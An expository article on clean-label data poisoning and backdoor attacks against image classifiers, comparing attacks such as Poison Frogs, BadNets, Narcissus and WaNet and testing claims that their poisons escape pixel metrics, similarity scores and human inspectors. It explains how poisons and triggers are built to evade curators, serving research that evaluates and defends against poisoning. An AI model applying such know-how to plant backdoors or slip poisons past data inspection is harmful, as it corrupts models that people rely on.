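# Testing whether clean-label poisons and triggers escape notice

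## Clean-label poisons, triggers and the claim that they go unnoticed

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. An attacker alters some of the training examples, or adds new ones, to change what the trained model does. Each altered or added example is called a poison. The attack is practical because developers often know little about the data they train on. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), traces the problem to the demand for large amounts of data, which leads practitioners to automate and outsource its collection and so lose trustworthy human supervision. Sometimes the attacker only has to post an image on the web and wait for a scraper to collect it.

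Researchers who propose a poisoning attack usually claim that whoever checks the data would let the poisons through. They describe the poisons as clean-label, invisible or stealthy, but these words cover several different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### How a classifier learns from labelled examples

Many of the experiments use image classifiers, programs that assign an image one class from a fixed list. The developer starts with a training set of images, each paired with a label. CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images often used in this literature, has ten classes (airplane, bird, frog and so on) with 5,000 training images in each.

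A deep neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by adjustable weights and applies a simple non-linear function, and the last layer produces a probability for every class. Training sets the weights. The loss measures how badly the network does on one example: it is high when the network gives the labelled class a low probability, and close to zero when it gives that class nearly all the probability. Training searches for the weights $w$ that make the average loss over all $n$ examples as small as possible. That average is

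$$L(w) = \frac{\ell(x_1, y_1; w) + \dots + \ell(x_n, y_n; w)}{n},$$

where $x_1$ is the first image, $y_1$ its label and $\ell$ the loss on a single example. Any regularity in the pixels that lowers the loss will do. If a small square in the corner goes with the label "bird" often enough, the network can come to rely on the square as readily as on wings and beaks. Examples that the network still gets wrong also have the largest effect on the weights, which some attackers exploit.

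Just before the output, the network has reduced the image to a list of numbers (2,048 of them in InceptionV3, a widely used image network). These numbers are the image's coordinates in feature space. Images of the same class tend to lie close together there, and the final layer separates the classes with flat boundaries. Developers with little data often use transfer learning, in which they freeze an existing network's earlier layers and train only the final layer on their own images. Training all the layers together is called end-to-end training.

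### Poisons with and without a trigger

A triggerless poison changes the model's answer on one particular test image, which the attacker does not alter. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, chose a photograph of a fish as the target and dogs as the base class. They adjusted the pixels of a dog picture until the network's features for it nearly matched those of the fish, while keeping the picture close to the original. The poison enters the training set with the label "dog". Training the final layer on it shifts the decision boundary to put the poison on the dog side, and because the fish has nearly the same features, the model classifies it as a dog too.

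Shafahi and colleagues ran this attack 1,099 times on a dog-or-fish classifier built on InceptionV3, using one poison and a different target each time. Every attempt succeeded, and accuracy on other images fell by 0.2% on average. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the final layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training examples (1,801) and could fit all of them, including the poison. A single poison failed against end-to-end training, which corrected the early layers and moved the poison's features back among those of its own class. The researchers needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target, to reach a success rate of about 60% on one pair of classes.

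A backdoor is a hidden rule in a model that the attacker can invoke repeatedly. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a classifier that recognized stop signs correctly unless they carried a trigger, a special sticker such as a yellow Post-it note, which made it classify them as speed-limit signs. Usually the attacker stamps the trigger onto a few training images from various classes and relabels them all as the target class, the class that triggered inputs should end up in. The model then learns to associate the trigger with that class during training. In the BadNets scenario the attacker also ran the training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that access to the data was enough: around 50 poisons among some 600,000 face images created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time.

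A triggerless attack adds nothing visible to the test inputs, while a backdoor attack exposes the model to something unusual both in training and in use.

### Where the clean-label requirement came from

The relabelling recipe puts visibly mislabelled images in the training set, such as pictures of ships and deer under the label "bird". In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2018) and the revised paper, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry argued that anyone who looked at the poisons would see that the labels were wrong, and that even a crude loss-based filter ranked some of them among the top candidates for inspection. They therefore required every poison to appear correctly labelled to a person.

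Stamping the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class keeps the labels plausible but barely works. With a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The network can classify a bird with a square in the corner from the bird alone, so training does little to make it rely on the square. Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to classify before adding the trigger, either with small pixel changes computed to confuse a separate network or by using an image generator to blend them slightly towards another class. With the pixel changes, 75 poisons were enough to exceed 50% success on half of the classes. Larger changes made the attack stronger but the labels less plausible, so requiring plausible labels limits the attack's strength.

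Shafahi and colleagues had already used the term "clean-label" for triggerless poisons because their attacker has no control over labels. A trusted person or outside process labels each image as it appears, and the poison has to work under that label. Turner and colleagues instead use clean labels to disguise their poisons. Both approaches need an image that fits its label, but only the second involves a claim about escaping notice, and a fairly narrow one. In their 2018 paper, Turner and colleagues accept that a filter may flag their poisons as outliers. They rely on the inspector then finding an odd image with a believable label, which is common in ordinary datasets. Their 2019 version makes the stronger claim that label-consistent attacks "would go undetected even upon human inspection". That follows only if the inspector checks nothing except the label.

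### Four claims behind the word "stealthy"

A stealth claim about a poison may mean any of these things:

- The label is correct: a person shown the altered image would still choose the label it carries.
- The change is imperceptible: a person shown the altered image and its original cannot tell them apart.
- The image is inconspicuous: a person who sees only the altered image notices nothing odd about it.
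- The poison is not a statistical outlier: a given measurement, of its pixels, its features or its loss, does not set it apart from clean examples.

If an attacker makes an imperceptible change to an ordinary, correctly labelled image and keeps its label, the poisoned image will also look ordinary and correctly labelled. The reverse does not hold, since a visibly altered image of a frog can still be correctly labelled as a frog. Human testing cannot show that a poison is statistically ordinary, because a program can measure differences that people cannot see.

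Writers in the field often treat being correctly labelled and looking unmodified as the same thing. *MetaPoison* (2020), a triggerless attack, includes both in its explanation of clean-label, saying that the poisons appear "unmodified and labeled correctly". *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) proposes going back to the literal meaning and comparing the labels with those that people would assign. According to the same review, attack papers tend to treat clean label as a yes-or-no property and limit how perceptible the change is as a proxy, because collecting human labels is laborious. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) does collect human labels for poisoned text, giving its annotators separate tasks for labelling a passage, rating how far it departs from the original and picking out the odd ones.

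An image can satisfy some of these claims without satisfying the others. For example, in their end-to-end experiments, Shafahi and colleagues made poisons from CIFAR-10 frogs so that the network would classify a certain airplane as a frog. They blended the airplane into each frog image at 30% opacity, then adjusted the result to bring its features close to the airplane's.

The label survives. At 30% opacity, in the researchers' own judgement, an unsuspecting labeller would almost certainly write "frog".

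It is doubtful that the overlaid poisons are imperceptible. Where the frog's pixel has the value 200 (on a scale from 0 to 255) and the airplane's has 100, the overlay changes the frog's pixel to 170, a shift of 30 levels. By contrast, the dog poisons in the transfer-learning experiment still worked when no pixel moved by more than 2 levels. Shafahi and colleagues found the overlay hard to notice for some targets, but a person comparing the clean and poisoned frogs side by side would have a fair chance of telling which was which.

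How noticeable the poison is depends on how the frog is shown. The airplane is often hard to recognise when the frog is shown alone at this tiny size, but it becomes noticeable at 50% opacity. Shafahi and colleagues add the conditions that the auditor should not know the target and should not see all the poisons side by side. Fifty frogs with the same faint airplane are much more suspicious than one. Several of the same researchers were later more critical of this kind of poison. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) started from pictures of hooks and tried to match a fish's features on several networks at once. They found the fish's tail in one poison and almost a whole fish in another, and concluded that human workers would notice.

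A network trained on clean data places the poisoned frog image among the airplanes, so automatically comparing that placement with the image's "frog" label could expose it as an outlier. But a network that has trained on the poison may have learned to place the image among the frogs, in which case the mismatch shrinks or disappears.

Other attacks are easier to notice from their labels than from their images. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight, smooth warping of the whole image as the trigger, which is hard to see even next to the original. It also relabels the warped images, so an inspector who missed the warping could still notice the wrong label. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes visually stealthy backdoors as generally needing changed labels.

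There are also many ways to be an outlier, one for each thing a defender might measure. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) measures the traces of backdoors separately in the images, in feature space and in the model's weights. Grond, an attack designed to leave little trace in the weights, generally did so, but its traces in the images were not necessarily small. Some authors use "stealth" even more broadly. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues count an attack as stealthier the less it lowers the model's accuracy on clean inputs, which doesn't measure whether anyone could find the poisons.

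### Who is looking, and when

A labeller sees an image without a label and must supply one, so only the correctness of the label matters at this stage. A data curator sees the image and label together and decides whether to keep them. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), which concerns image generators, put evaluators in a similar role by warning them that an attacker might have manipulated some images, then having them judge images one at a time for use in training. A curator rarely has the clean original for comparison, though one who suspects a tampered copy of a public dataset could fetch it. An automated filter works on whatever numbers its designer chose, not on how the image looks to a person. Scraped data may have no human observer, in which case only the filter matters.

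The remaining observer is the person who encounters a triggered input while the model is in use, perhaps a guard beside a face-recognition gate or a driver passing a stop sign with a note stuck on it. The trigger this person sees can be much more visible than the one in the training set. Chen and colleagues blend a pattern $k$ into an image $x$ by computing $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, with a small $\alpha$ for training and a larger one afterwards. In one version they mixed a pair of sunglasses into training faces at 20% strength, which they considered hard to spot. At test time the sunglasses appeared at full strength, as if someone had put them on, and 57 poisons gave a success rate above 90%. Turner and colleagues did much the same with their corner pattern. Wherever the faint version worked more than 20% of the time, making the pattern fully visible at test time raised the success rate to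 nearly 100%.

A test on the training images therefore cannot support a claim about the triggered inputs, or vice versa. WaNet shows why it matters not to generalize from triggered inputs to training images. Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker trains the model and then delivers it, so the customer never sees the training data. Their claim of imperceptibility matters most for the inputs the model receives after delivery, and it does not settle what a curator with access to the poisoned dataset would find.

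### Seven attacks that recur

*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) replaced the arbitrary trigger with a pattern optimised to strengthen whatever the network associates with the target class. The attacker needs only training examples from that class and some loosely related public images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset than CIFAR-10, altering 0.05% of the training data made the network classify 85.81% of triggered test images as the target class. Zeng and colleagues assume that the poisoned images will pass human inspection because the pixel changes are capped in size and the labels look right.

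The table lists Narcissus with the other attacks under the short names that researchers commonly use.

| Attack | Source | Trigger | Labels of the poisons | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | Shafahi and colleagues | None | Correct | Moves base-class images close to the target in feature space |
| Convex polytope | Zhu and colleagues | None | Correct | Surrounds the target in feature space with several poisons |
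| Label-consistent backdoor | Turner and colleagues | Corner pattern, sometimes faint | Correct | Makes target-class images hard to classify, then adds the pattern |
| Narcissus | Zeng and colleagues | Optimised noise-like pattern | Correct | Adds the pattern to a few target-class images |
| BadNets | Gu and colleagues | Visible patch or sticker | Changed | Stamps the patch on images and relabels them |
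| Blend | Chen and colleagues | Picture or random pattern mixed into the whole image | Changed | Mixes the pattern in faintly and assigns the target label |
| WaNet | Nguyen and Tran | Slight warping of the image | Changed | Warps and relabels images while controlling the training |

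## Pixel-norm bounds and image-similarity scores

Researchers who call a poison imperceptible usually support the claim with a number for the distance between the poisoned image and its original. Some set the number in advance, as a bound the poison may not exceed, and others measure the finished poison. Some include the bound in their definition of a clean-label attack. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, describe an attacker who adds "human-imperceptible perturbations" of limited size to ordinary images, and say the limit keeps the attack inconspicuous. The bound is then used to support two claims, that people cannot see the perturbation and that the attack is inconspicuous, but it measures neither directly.

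### Norms and PSNR on a small image

A colour image is a list of numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Researchers often divide the numbers by 255, so that a change of 8 levels becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. Subtracting the original from the poison leaves one difference for each number, $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d$. The two usual measures of their size are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}.$$

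The l-infinity norm is the largest single change in the image. A bound of 8/255 under this norm lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 levels in either direction. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, so it grows with both the size and the number of changes. Both are p-norms, which raise the size of each difference to the power $p$, add the results and take the $p$-th root. With $p = 1$ the norm is the total amount of change, and as $p$ grows the largest difference counts for more.

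PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the l2 norm as an average over the image, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{d}, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{MSE}}.$$

The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher value means that the images are closer. Halving every change adds about 6 dB.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color channels each, or 3,072 values. If an attacker changes every value by the full 8/255, the l2 norm of the perturbation is $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$ and the PSNR is about 30 dB. At 16/255, the l2 norm doubles to 3.48 and the PSNR falls to about 24 dB. These are worst cases, so an 8/255 bound already guarantees a PSNR above 30 dB, and reporting that the poisons exceed this threshold adds no information.

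Now suppose the attacker changes only one pixel, from black to white. Three numbers change by 1 each. The l2 norm is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ and the PSNR is again about 30 dB, both almost the same as for a faint haze of 8 levels over the whole image. The l-infinity norm is 1, or 255/255, about 32 times as high as for the haze. A small bright patch has a low l2 norm only if it is very small, though researchers often describe small bright patches in general that way. A patch of 3 × 3 pixels that changes each of its 27 numbers by half the full range has an l2 norm of 2.6, which is between those of the haze at 8/255 and at 16/255.

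The l2 norm also depends on image size. A full 8/255 change to a 299 × 299 photograph, which has 268,203 numbers, gives an l2 norm of about 16 instead of 1.74, while its PSNR stays at 30 dB. Some authors compute the norm on the 0-to-255 scale, which multiplies it by 255. An l2 bound therefore means little unless the paper states both the resolution and the scale.

### Scores designed to follow human vision

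The norms compare two images position by position, so shifting a picture slightly can change most of its pixel values even though it looks the same to a viewer. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, note that l2 distance and PSNR disagree with human vision on blurring and on spatial changes such as these shifts. Two other scores are meant to match human vision more closely.

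SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images. For a window $x$ of the original and the matching window $y$ of the poison, it uses the averages $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, which measures how far the two windows vary together:

$$\text{SSIM} = B \times P, \qquad B = \frac{c_1 + 2\mu_x\mu_y}{c_1 + \mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2}, \qquad P = \frac{c_2 + 2\sigma_{xy}}{c_2 + \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}.$$

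$B$ compares brightness and $P$ compares pattern. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1, keep the fractions stable in dark or flat windows. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

If an attacker adds random noise of plus or minus 8/255 to a window of plain blue sky, the window's score falls to about 0.48 because the original has no pattern for the noisy version to match. The same noise leaves the score at about 0.99 on a window of foliage whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2. These scores fit the everyday observation that grain shows up in a clear sky and disappears among leaves, whereas an l-infinity bound allows both changes equally.

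LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, feeds both images through a trained image network and compares the network's internal numbers. At each position in each layer the network produces a list of values. LPIPS scales every list to length 1, divides by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and joins the results from all the layers into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The distance between two images is then

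$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2,$$

with 0 for identical images and larger values for less similar ones. Laidlaw and colleagues used this plain version, while the original also applies weights learned from people's judgements. The choice of network matters too. Distances computed with AlexNet, an older image classifier, tended to be about twice those computed with the newer ResNet-50, so LPIPS values from two papers may not be on the same scale.

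### What people notice

Poisoning research took its pixel-norm bounds from work on adversarial attacks, which alter an image at test time to fool a trained classifier. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers in that field and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms. A fifth of the 27 assumed, without offering evidence, that norms match human perception. Half used norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

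Sen and colleagues then tested, for every $p$ at once, whether the p-norm matches human perception. If some p-norm did, each image would have a threshold below which a typical person noticed no change and above which they did. When an attacker changes $s$ of an image's pixel values by the same amount $a$, the p-norm of the change is $a s^{1/p}$. Two changes with the same $s$ and $a$ therefore have equal norms whatever $p$ is, so if any p-norm matched perception, people should start to notice both at the same $a$.

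The participants looked at photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels. They pressed arrow keys to strengthen a change to the image one step at a time, could go back to the original whenever they liked, and submitted the first version that looked just noticeably different. Sen and colleagues kept the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check, in which heavy noise appeared suddenly at step 20.

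The researchers altered 288 red values in a picture of a cat. When they scattered the changes over the picture, the median participant noticed at 62 levels. When they placed the changes around the cat's eyes, the median was 37 levels. No p-norm can account for that difference, because p-norms ignore where in the picture a change falls.

The l-infinity norm was a particularly poor guide to what participants could see. Many gave up on a trial that altered the red value of a single pixel, because they could see no difference even at 128 levels, the largest change available. A square of 101 × 101 pixels in the middle of the cat became noticeable at a median of 12 levels. A bound of 16/255 would therefore allow a noticeable change to the square but forbid the single-pixel change that many participants could not see.

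The l2 norm's failure matters more for poisons. On the macaw image, one change pulled every number towards mid-grey, and the median participant noticed it at about 8.5 levels per number. A noise pattern computed to fool a classifier became noticeable at about a quarter of that l2 distance, or roughly 2 levels per number on average. Attackers who optimise poisons produce similar noise patterns. However, detection was easy in this set-up because participants were looking for a difference and could see the original with one key press. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that a real inspector may not have the original.

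SSIM did not fit the judgements either, nor did a distance based on a network's internal features. The p-norm with $p = 3$, which is rarely used, approximated the judgements best among the measures tested.

Laidlaw and colleagues got a better result for LPIPS with a different method. They showed each participant two images for one second each, with a quarter-second blank screen in between, and asked whether the images were the same or different. Usually one was a photograph from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of a large photo collection, and the other an altered copy. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven types of attack at three strengths each. As a check, they included pairs of identical images, which participants called different 4.1% of the time.

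For changes under an l-infinity bound, participants who looked briefly at each pair answered "different" for 7% of pairs at 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. The rate at 2/255 is close to the error rate on identical pairs, but the rate at 8/255 is much higher, although many papers treat changes of that size as invisible. The test did not include bounds above 8/255, such as the 16/255 that several poisoning attacks use.

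The researchers also compared each attack's average LPIPS distance with the share of its pairs that people called different. With AlexNet as the network, the correlation was 0.94, well above that for the l2 norm. Because this is a correlation between averages, it supports ranking attacks by LPIPS but does not show that an LPIPS score predicts whether someone will notice a particular image. The link can be loose even within this study. At the same LPIPS bound of 0.5, participants noticed one of Laidlaw and colleagues' two LPIPS-bounded attacks in 9% of pairs and the other in 27%, though part of the gap may arise because one attack stayed further below the bound.

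The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sen and colleagues looked for a measure that gives all just-noticeable changes the same score, and a measure can fail that test while still tracking average visibility quite well. Only Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS, and their results support using it over the l2 norm to roughly rank changes by visibility. Neither study supports a fixed threshold below which people notice nothing.

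### Clean-label attacks with visible changes

Shafahi and colleagues, in the feature-collision attack described earlier, set no bound on the pixels. They chose each poison to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\|f(x) - f(x_t)\|_2^2 + \beta \|x - x_b\|_2^2,$$

where $f$ gives an image's features, $x_t$ is the target and $x_b$ is the base image. Goldblum and colleagues explain that the term with $\beta$ promotes the clean-label property, because a poison that stays near its base image looks like that image and so appears correctly labelled. But a penalty only makes pixel changes costly. If the target's features are hard to match, the program that minimises the sum can accept a large pixel change in return for a better match.

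Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) saw this happen in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* when they reran feature collision, the convex polytope attack, the label-consistent backdoor and the hidden-trigger backdoor on CIFAR-10. The original papers had all presented their attacks as producing natural-looking clean-label poisons. In the hidden-trigger attack, the poison's features match those of an image with the trigger, so the trigger never appears in the training data.

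The table shows the limits that Schwarzschild and colleagues used to reproduce the original experiments. The l2 and PSNR columns are calculated from those limits for a 32 × 32 image.

| Attack | Limit on each pixel value | Largest possible l2 | Lowest possible PSNR | Poisons | Success in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | None, only the penalty | No limit | No limit | 50 | 92% |
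| Convex polytope | 25.5/255 | 5.5 | 20 dB | 5 | 88% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 16/255 | 3.5 | 24 dB | 500 | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 16/255 | 3.5 | 24 dB | 800 | 69% |

The success rates come from different networks and training methods, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. The smallest bound Turner and colleagues tried for the label-consistent backdoor was 8/255. The value 25.5/255 is 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale.

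Schwarzschild and colleagues print examples from two of the attacks. Feature collision made a picture of a cat unrecognisable, and the convex polytope attack made a picture of an airplane extremely noisy. If nobody can recognise the cat, a person would no longer choose the label "cat", so the poison is not clean-label in even the narrowest sense. A labeller may well still see an airplane in the noisy picture, so its label could still be right, but a curator would notice the noise. That noise is awkward for Zhu and colleagues, who proposed the convex polytope attack and had criticised feature-collision poisons for showing visible traces of the target.

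The feature-collision result looks inconsistent with the dog poisons that Shafahi and colleagues made by changing no pixel value by more than 2 levels. Image size is one likely reason. Their network normally takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, which have 87 times as many pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the features. Their final-layer experiment also kept the network's features fixed, which made the match easier to preserve. A claim of invisibility for one dataset and training method may therefore not hold for another.

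Schwarzschild and colleagues then applied one l-infinity bound of 8/255 to all four attacks, replacing the penalty in feature collision with a hard limit, and every attack became less effective. An attack paper's success rate and its stealth claim therefore both depend on the bound, so a success rate measured under a large bound can't be paired with the subtlety achieved under a small one. The lack of a common limit had already distorted comparisons between attacks. Zhu and colleagues, for example, compared their bounded attack with a version of feature collision that had only the penalty.

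The researchers chose the l-infinity bound because most of the attacks they studied are meant to leave images looking unchanged. They add that avoiding automated detection may matter more than visual similarity in many settings, and a small bound does not guarantee that an attack will avoid it.

### Image changes in ten backdoor attacks

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* has the most detailed image measurements, applying ten measures to ten backdoor attacks on four datasets. The next table gives four of the measures for some of these attacks on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten classes, here scaled to 80 × 80 pixels. The l-infinity norm is in levels out of 255. BppAttack's trigger reduces the number of colour levels in the image, and Grond is a clean-label attack in which the attacker also controls the training.

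| Attack | l-infinity | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 5 | 40.6 dB | 0.983 | 0.002 |
| WaNet | 48 | 33.3 dB | 0.981 | 0.014 |
| BadNets | 224 | 26.0 dB | 0.981 | 0.015 |
| Grond | 9 | 31.6 dB | 0.882 | 0.048 |
| Narcissus, training images | 16 | 24.2 dB | 0.861 | 0.113 |
| Blend | 50 | 20.0 dB | 0.697 | 0.203 |
| Narcissus, triggered test images | 48 | 15.0 dB | 0.615 | 0.428 |

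BppAttack and WaNet score well on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, but the l-infinity values don't follow the same pattern. The l-infinity value is 48 for both WaNet and Narcissus's triggered test images, although their PSNR differs by 18 dB. WaNet's warping changes a typical pixel value by about 3 levels and reaches 48 only in places. The Narcissus trigger changes pixel values by about 44 levels on average, which is close to its maximum across the whole image.

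BadNets shows the opposite problem. Its patch is plainly visible and has by far the worst l-infinity norm, but SSIM and LPIPS rate the patched image about as highly as WaNet's warped one. Both scores average over the whole picture, most of which the patch leaves untouched, while a curator's attention does not average in this way. A good SSIM score therefore cannot establish that a trigger is hard to see, particularly when the change is small and local.

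Across all 76 backdoored models in the main comparison, the image measures ranked the attacks fairly similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.69 within a dataset (1 would mean identical orderings). The main exception was the l-infinity norm, which correlated weakly or even negatively with some of the others. PSNR is computed from mean squared error, so the two always agree, and reporting both provides no more evidence than reporting one.

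The two rows for Narcissus come from one attack. On CIFAR-10, it changed the training images by at most 16/255 and the triggered test images by 48/255. The training change had an l2 norm of 3.43, close to the maximum of 3.48 that its bound allowed. At test time, the l2 norm reached 10 and the PSNR fell to 14.9 dB. A paper that quotes only 16/255 therefore describes only the change a curator would see. The size of the changes also depends on the dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, the study measured changes of about 51 levels in the Narcissus training images and about 150 in the test images.

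Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, two attacks designed to hide their poisons' features, also use a stronger trigger at test time than in training. On CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend's PSNR was 26.4 dB for the poisons and 20.9 dB for triggered test images.

When the researchers ranked ten attacks on each image measure and averaged the rankings, Narcissus changed images the most. BppAttack changed them the least, followed by an attack that edits a finished model and then by WaNet. The attacks that change an image least are therefore ones that relabel their poisons or tamper with the model. An attacker who must keep the correct label has less freedom, since the model can learn that label from the image's own content instead of the trigger. Grond shows that a clean-label attack can work with smaller changes than Narcissus makes, but its attacker has to control the training.

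Small changes also make triggers harder to learn, and networks have trouble learning those of BppAttack and WaNet from few poisons. On Imagenette, BppAttack succeeded on 73.6% of triggered images when it poisoned 5% of the training data but on only 1% when it poisoned 0.3%. BadNets, with its visible patch, still reached 86.7% at the lower rate. Good similarity scores are not useful evidence of an attack's stealth if they were measured at a poisoning rate where the attack fails.

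### The case for bounds, and what they leave out

Pixel bounds remain in use for practical reasons. Anyone with the two images can recompute a norm in a fraction of a second and get the same answer, whereas a human study needs participants, attention checks and money. Bounds also make attacks comparable, which is why Schwarzschild and colleagues argue for a standard one. They are also easy to enforce, because the program can cut back any pixel value that has moved too far after each step of the computation. An LPIPS bound takes more work to enforce. Laidlaw and colleagues had to run a search that called the network repeatedly to keep their altered test images within one.

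Some defences need a norm to state what they guarantee. Hong and colleagues add random noise to every training image, remove it with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to take noise out of pictures), and train a classifier on the result. They repeat this many times and let the classifiers vote on each test image. If the vote stays the same under large random noise, a mathematical result guarantees that no sufficiently small change to the training data could have altered it. The proof requires an exact definition of "small", which the l2 norm provides.

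The guarantee covers only small changes, though. Hong and colleagues add up the changes across all the training images, and the radius they quote for their main transfer-learning result is 0.1. A full 8/255 change to a single CIFAR-10 image already has an l2 norm of 1.74. The evidence that the defence stops realistic poisons comes from their experiments, in which the lightest noise cut attack success rates from as high as 100% to 4% or less.

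The deeper limitation is that every measure in this section compares a poison with its original. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* lists the clean image and the trigger as requirements for all ten of its image measures. The researchers have both because they made the poisons, but a curator who receives a scraped picture has neither and cannot compute any of these scores.

A curator who has the original image hardly needs a pixel-norm bound or a similarity score. Subtracting one file from the other reveals a change of 1/255 as surely as a change of 48/255, unless someone has resized or compressed the image and so added harmless differences. The size of the bound then matters mainly to a person who compares the two images by eye. For a person who sees only the poison, even a large distance from the original is little evidence that the image will look suspicious. A clean photograph of a different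 frog would usually be further from the original than any poison in these tables, and no curator would find it odd.

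## Human inspection of poisoned images

Similarity scores can't establish whether a curator would notice a poison, so some researchers have shown poisoned images to people. Their studies differ in what participants see and what they have to decide, and each design tests a different claim about stealth.

In a side-by-side comparison, participants see the poison next to its clean original and either rate how alike the two look or say which is the poison. This tests whether the change is imperceptible. The test is strict because participants can search for any difference, so people who cannot find the change here are unlikely to notice it without the original. If they do find it, the poison may still be inconspicuous to someone who sees it alone.

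In a picking test, participants see a group of different images and must choose the one they think an attacker altered. They have no original to compare it with, so the test measures whether the poisoned image stands out among ordinary ones. In a group of five, a participant who guesses at random has a one in five chance of being right.

In a single-image test, participants accept or reject one image at a time. If each image comes with its label, the task resembles a data curator's and tests at once whether the label is correct and whether the image is inconspicuous. Without the label, it tests only whether the image is inconspicuous, which matches the situation of someone who sees a triggered input while the model is in use.

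### What professional inspectors caught

Goldblum and colleagues, in the survey described at the start, attributed data poisoning partly to the loss of human supervision. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested whether restoring that supervision would solve the problem. They wanted to pick a small clean subset out of a poisoned dataset, because many defences need some clean examples. Four of the six researchers had also worked on the Narcissus attack.

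The researchers built 16 poisoned sets from CIFAR-10, one for each attack. Each set had 1,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. They recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and assigned three to each set. No inspector saw more than one set, so nobody could apply what they had learned from one attack to another. Inspectors viewed each image with its label on a web page and decided whether the image was clean and consistent with the label.

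One of the attacks changed only the labels, replacing them with random wrong ones. Ten changed both the image and the label, among them BadNets, WaNet and a version of Blend that mixes in random noise. The other five changed the image and kept the correct label. These were the label-consistent backdoor, the hidden-trigger backdoor and three versions of Narcissus: the standard one, one confined to a watermark-like shape and one with a smooth pattern.

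Three inspectors each judged 100 poisons that had only a wrong label and caught 91.67% of them (275 of 300 judgements). They missed an average of 10.8% of the poisons from the ten attacks that changed both image and label, slightly more than the 8.33% they missed when only the label was wrong, even though several of these images carried a visible trigger. This suggests that the inspectors relied mostly on the labels. They missed over 86% of the poisons from the five attacks with correct labels. Across the whole study, they rejected 9.13% of the clean images.

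Suppose a curator starts with 900 clean images and 100 poisons and discards everything that one of these inspectors rejects. About 818 clean images remain. If the attacker changed both images and labels, about 11 poisons also remain, and the poisoned share falls from 10% to 1.3%. If the attacker changed only the images, about 86 poisons remain and the share is still 9.5%, so the curator has discarded about 82 clean images to remove about 14 poisons. Even 1.3% may be too much for a defence that relies on a set of clean examples, since several of the defences Zeng and colleagues tested broke down when 3% or less of those examples were poisons.

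### Sensitivity and caution

The number of clean images an inspector rejects matters as much as the number of poisons they catch, because an inspector who rejects everything catches every poison without being able to tell poisoned images from clean ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm.

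The theory assumes that each image gives the inspector some impression of suspiciousness. The impressions from clean images follow a bell curve, and those from poisons follow another of the same width, shifted towards suspicion. The inspector rejects every image whose impression lies above a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

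$$d' = z(\text{recall}) - z(\text{false positive rate}).$$

Recall is the share of poisons that the inspector rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that the inspector rejects. The function $z(p)$ gives the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the values below it, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. When $d' = 0$, the inspector rejects poisons and clean images equally often. When $d' = 1$ and the cut-off lies halfway between the curves, the inspector rejects 69% of the poisons and 31% of the clean images.

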